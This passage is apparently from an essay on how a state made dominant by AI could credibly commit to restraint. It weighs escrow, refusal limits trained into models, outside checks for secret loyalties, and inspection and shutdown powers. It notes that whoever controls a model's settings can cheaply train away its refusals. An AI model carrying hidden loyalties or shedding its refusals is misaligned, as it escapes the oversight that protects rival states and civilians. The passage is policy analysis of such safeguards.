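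- **Assets held in escrow**, which the United States would lose if it broke its word, give it a reason to keep it. But if AI made the country vastly richer, a sum that seems enormous today could become trivial.
- **Limits built into AI systems** could make some actions impossible. A developer might train its models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or remove the dangerous abilities altogether.

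The last option would constrain a leader most if it worked, but rivals would have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. The limits would also have to carry over to every later system that the AI helped to design. And a model that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons.

Patell and Guest conclude that a state certain to become dominant would find it difficult to commit credibly to restraint. This is easier while rivals doubt that dominance is possible, or expect it to be temporary, because they need less reassurance. This favours making commitments early and combining several of them.

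Their proposal covers only threats to the survival of rival states. The United States could keep such a promise to China and still arm a client that was massacring civilians, and the same promise from China would not protect Uyghurs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar come closer to addressing this problem. They want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and make sure that no small group has sole access to the most capable systems.

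Developers could apply the same approach to atrocity crimes, so that an automated army would refuse some of the orders a decent soldier would refuse. An order to shoot prisoners is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to judge whether an air strike will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. Anyone who controls a model's internal settings can also cheaply train it to stop refusing. These refusals would therefore offer little protection unless someone outside the ruler's control could inspect the systems and shut them down.
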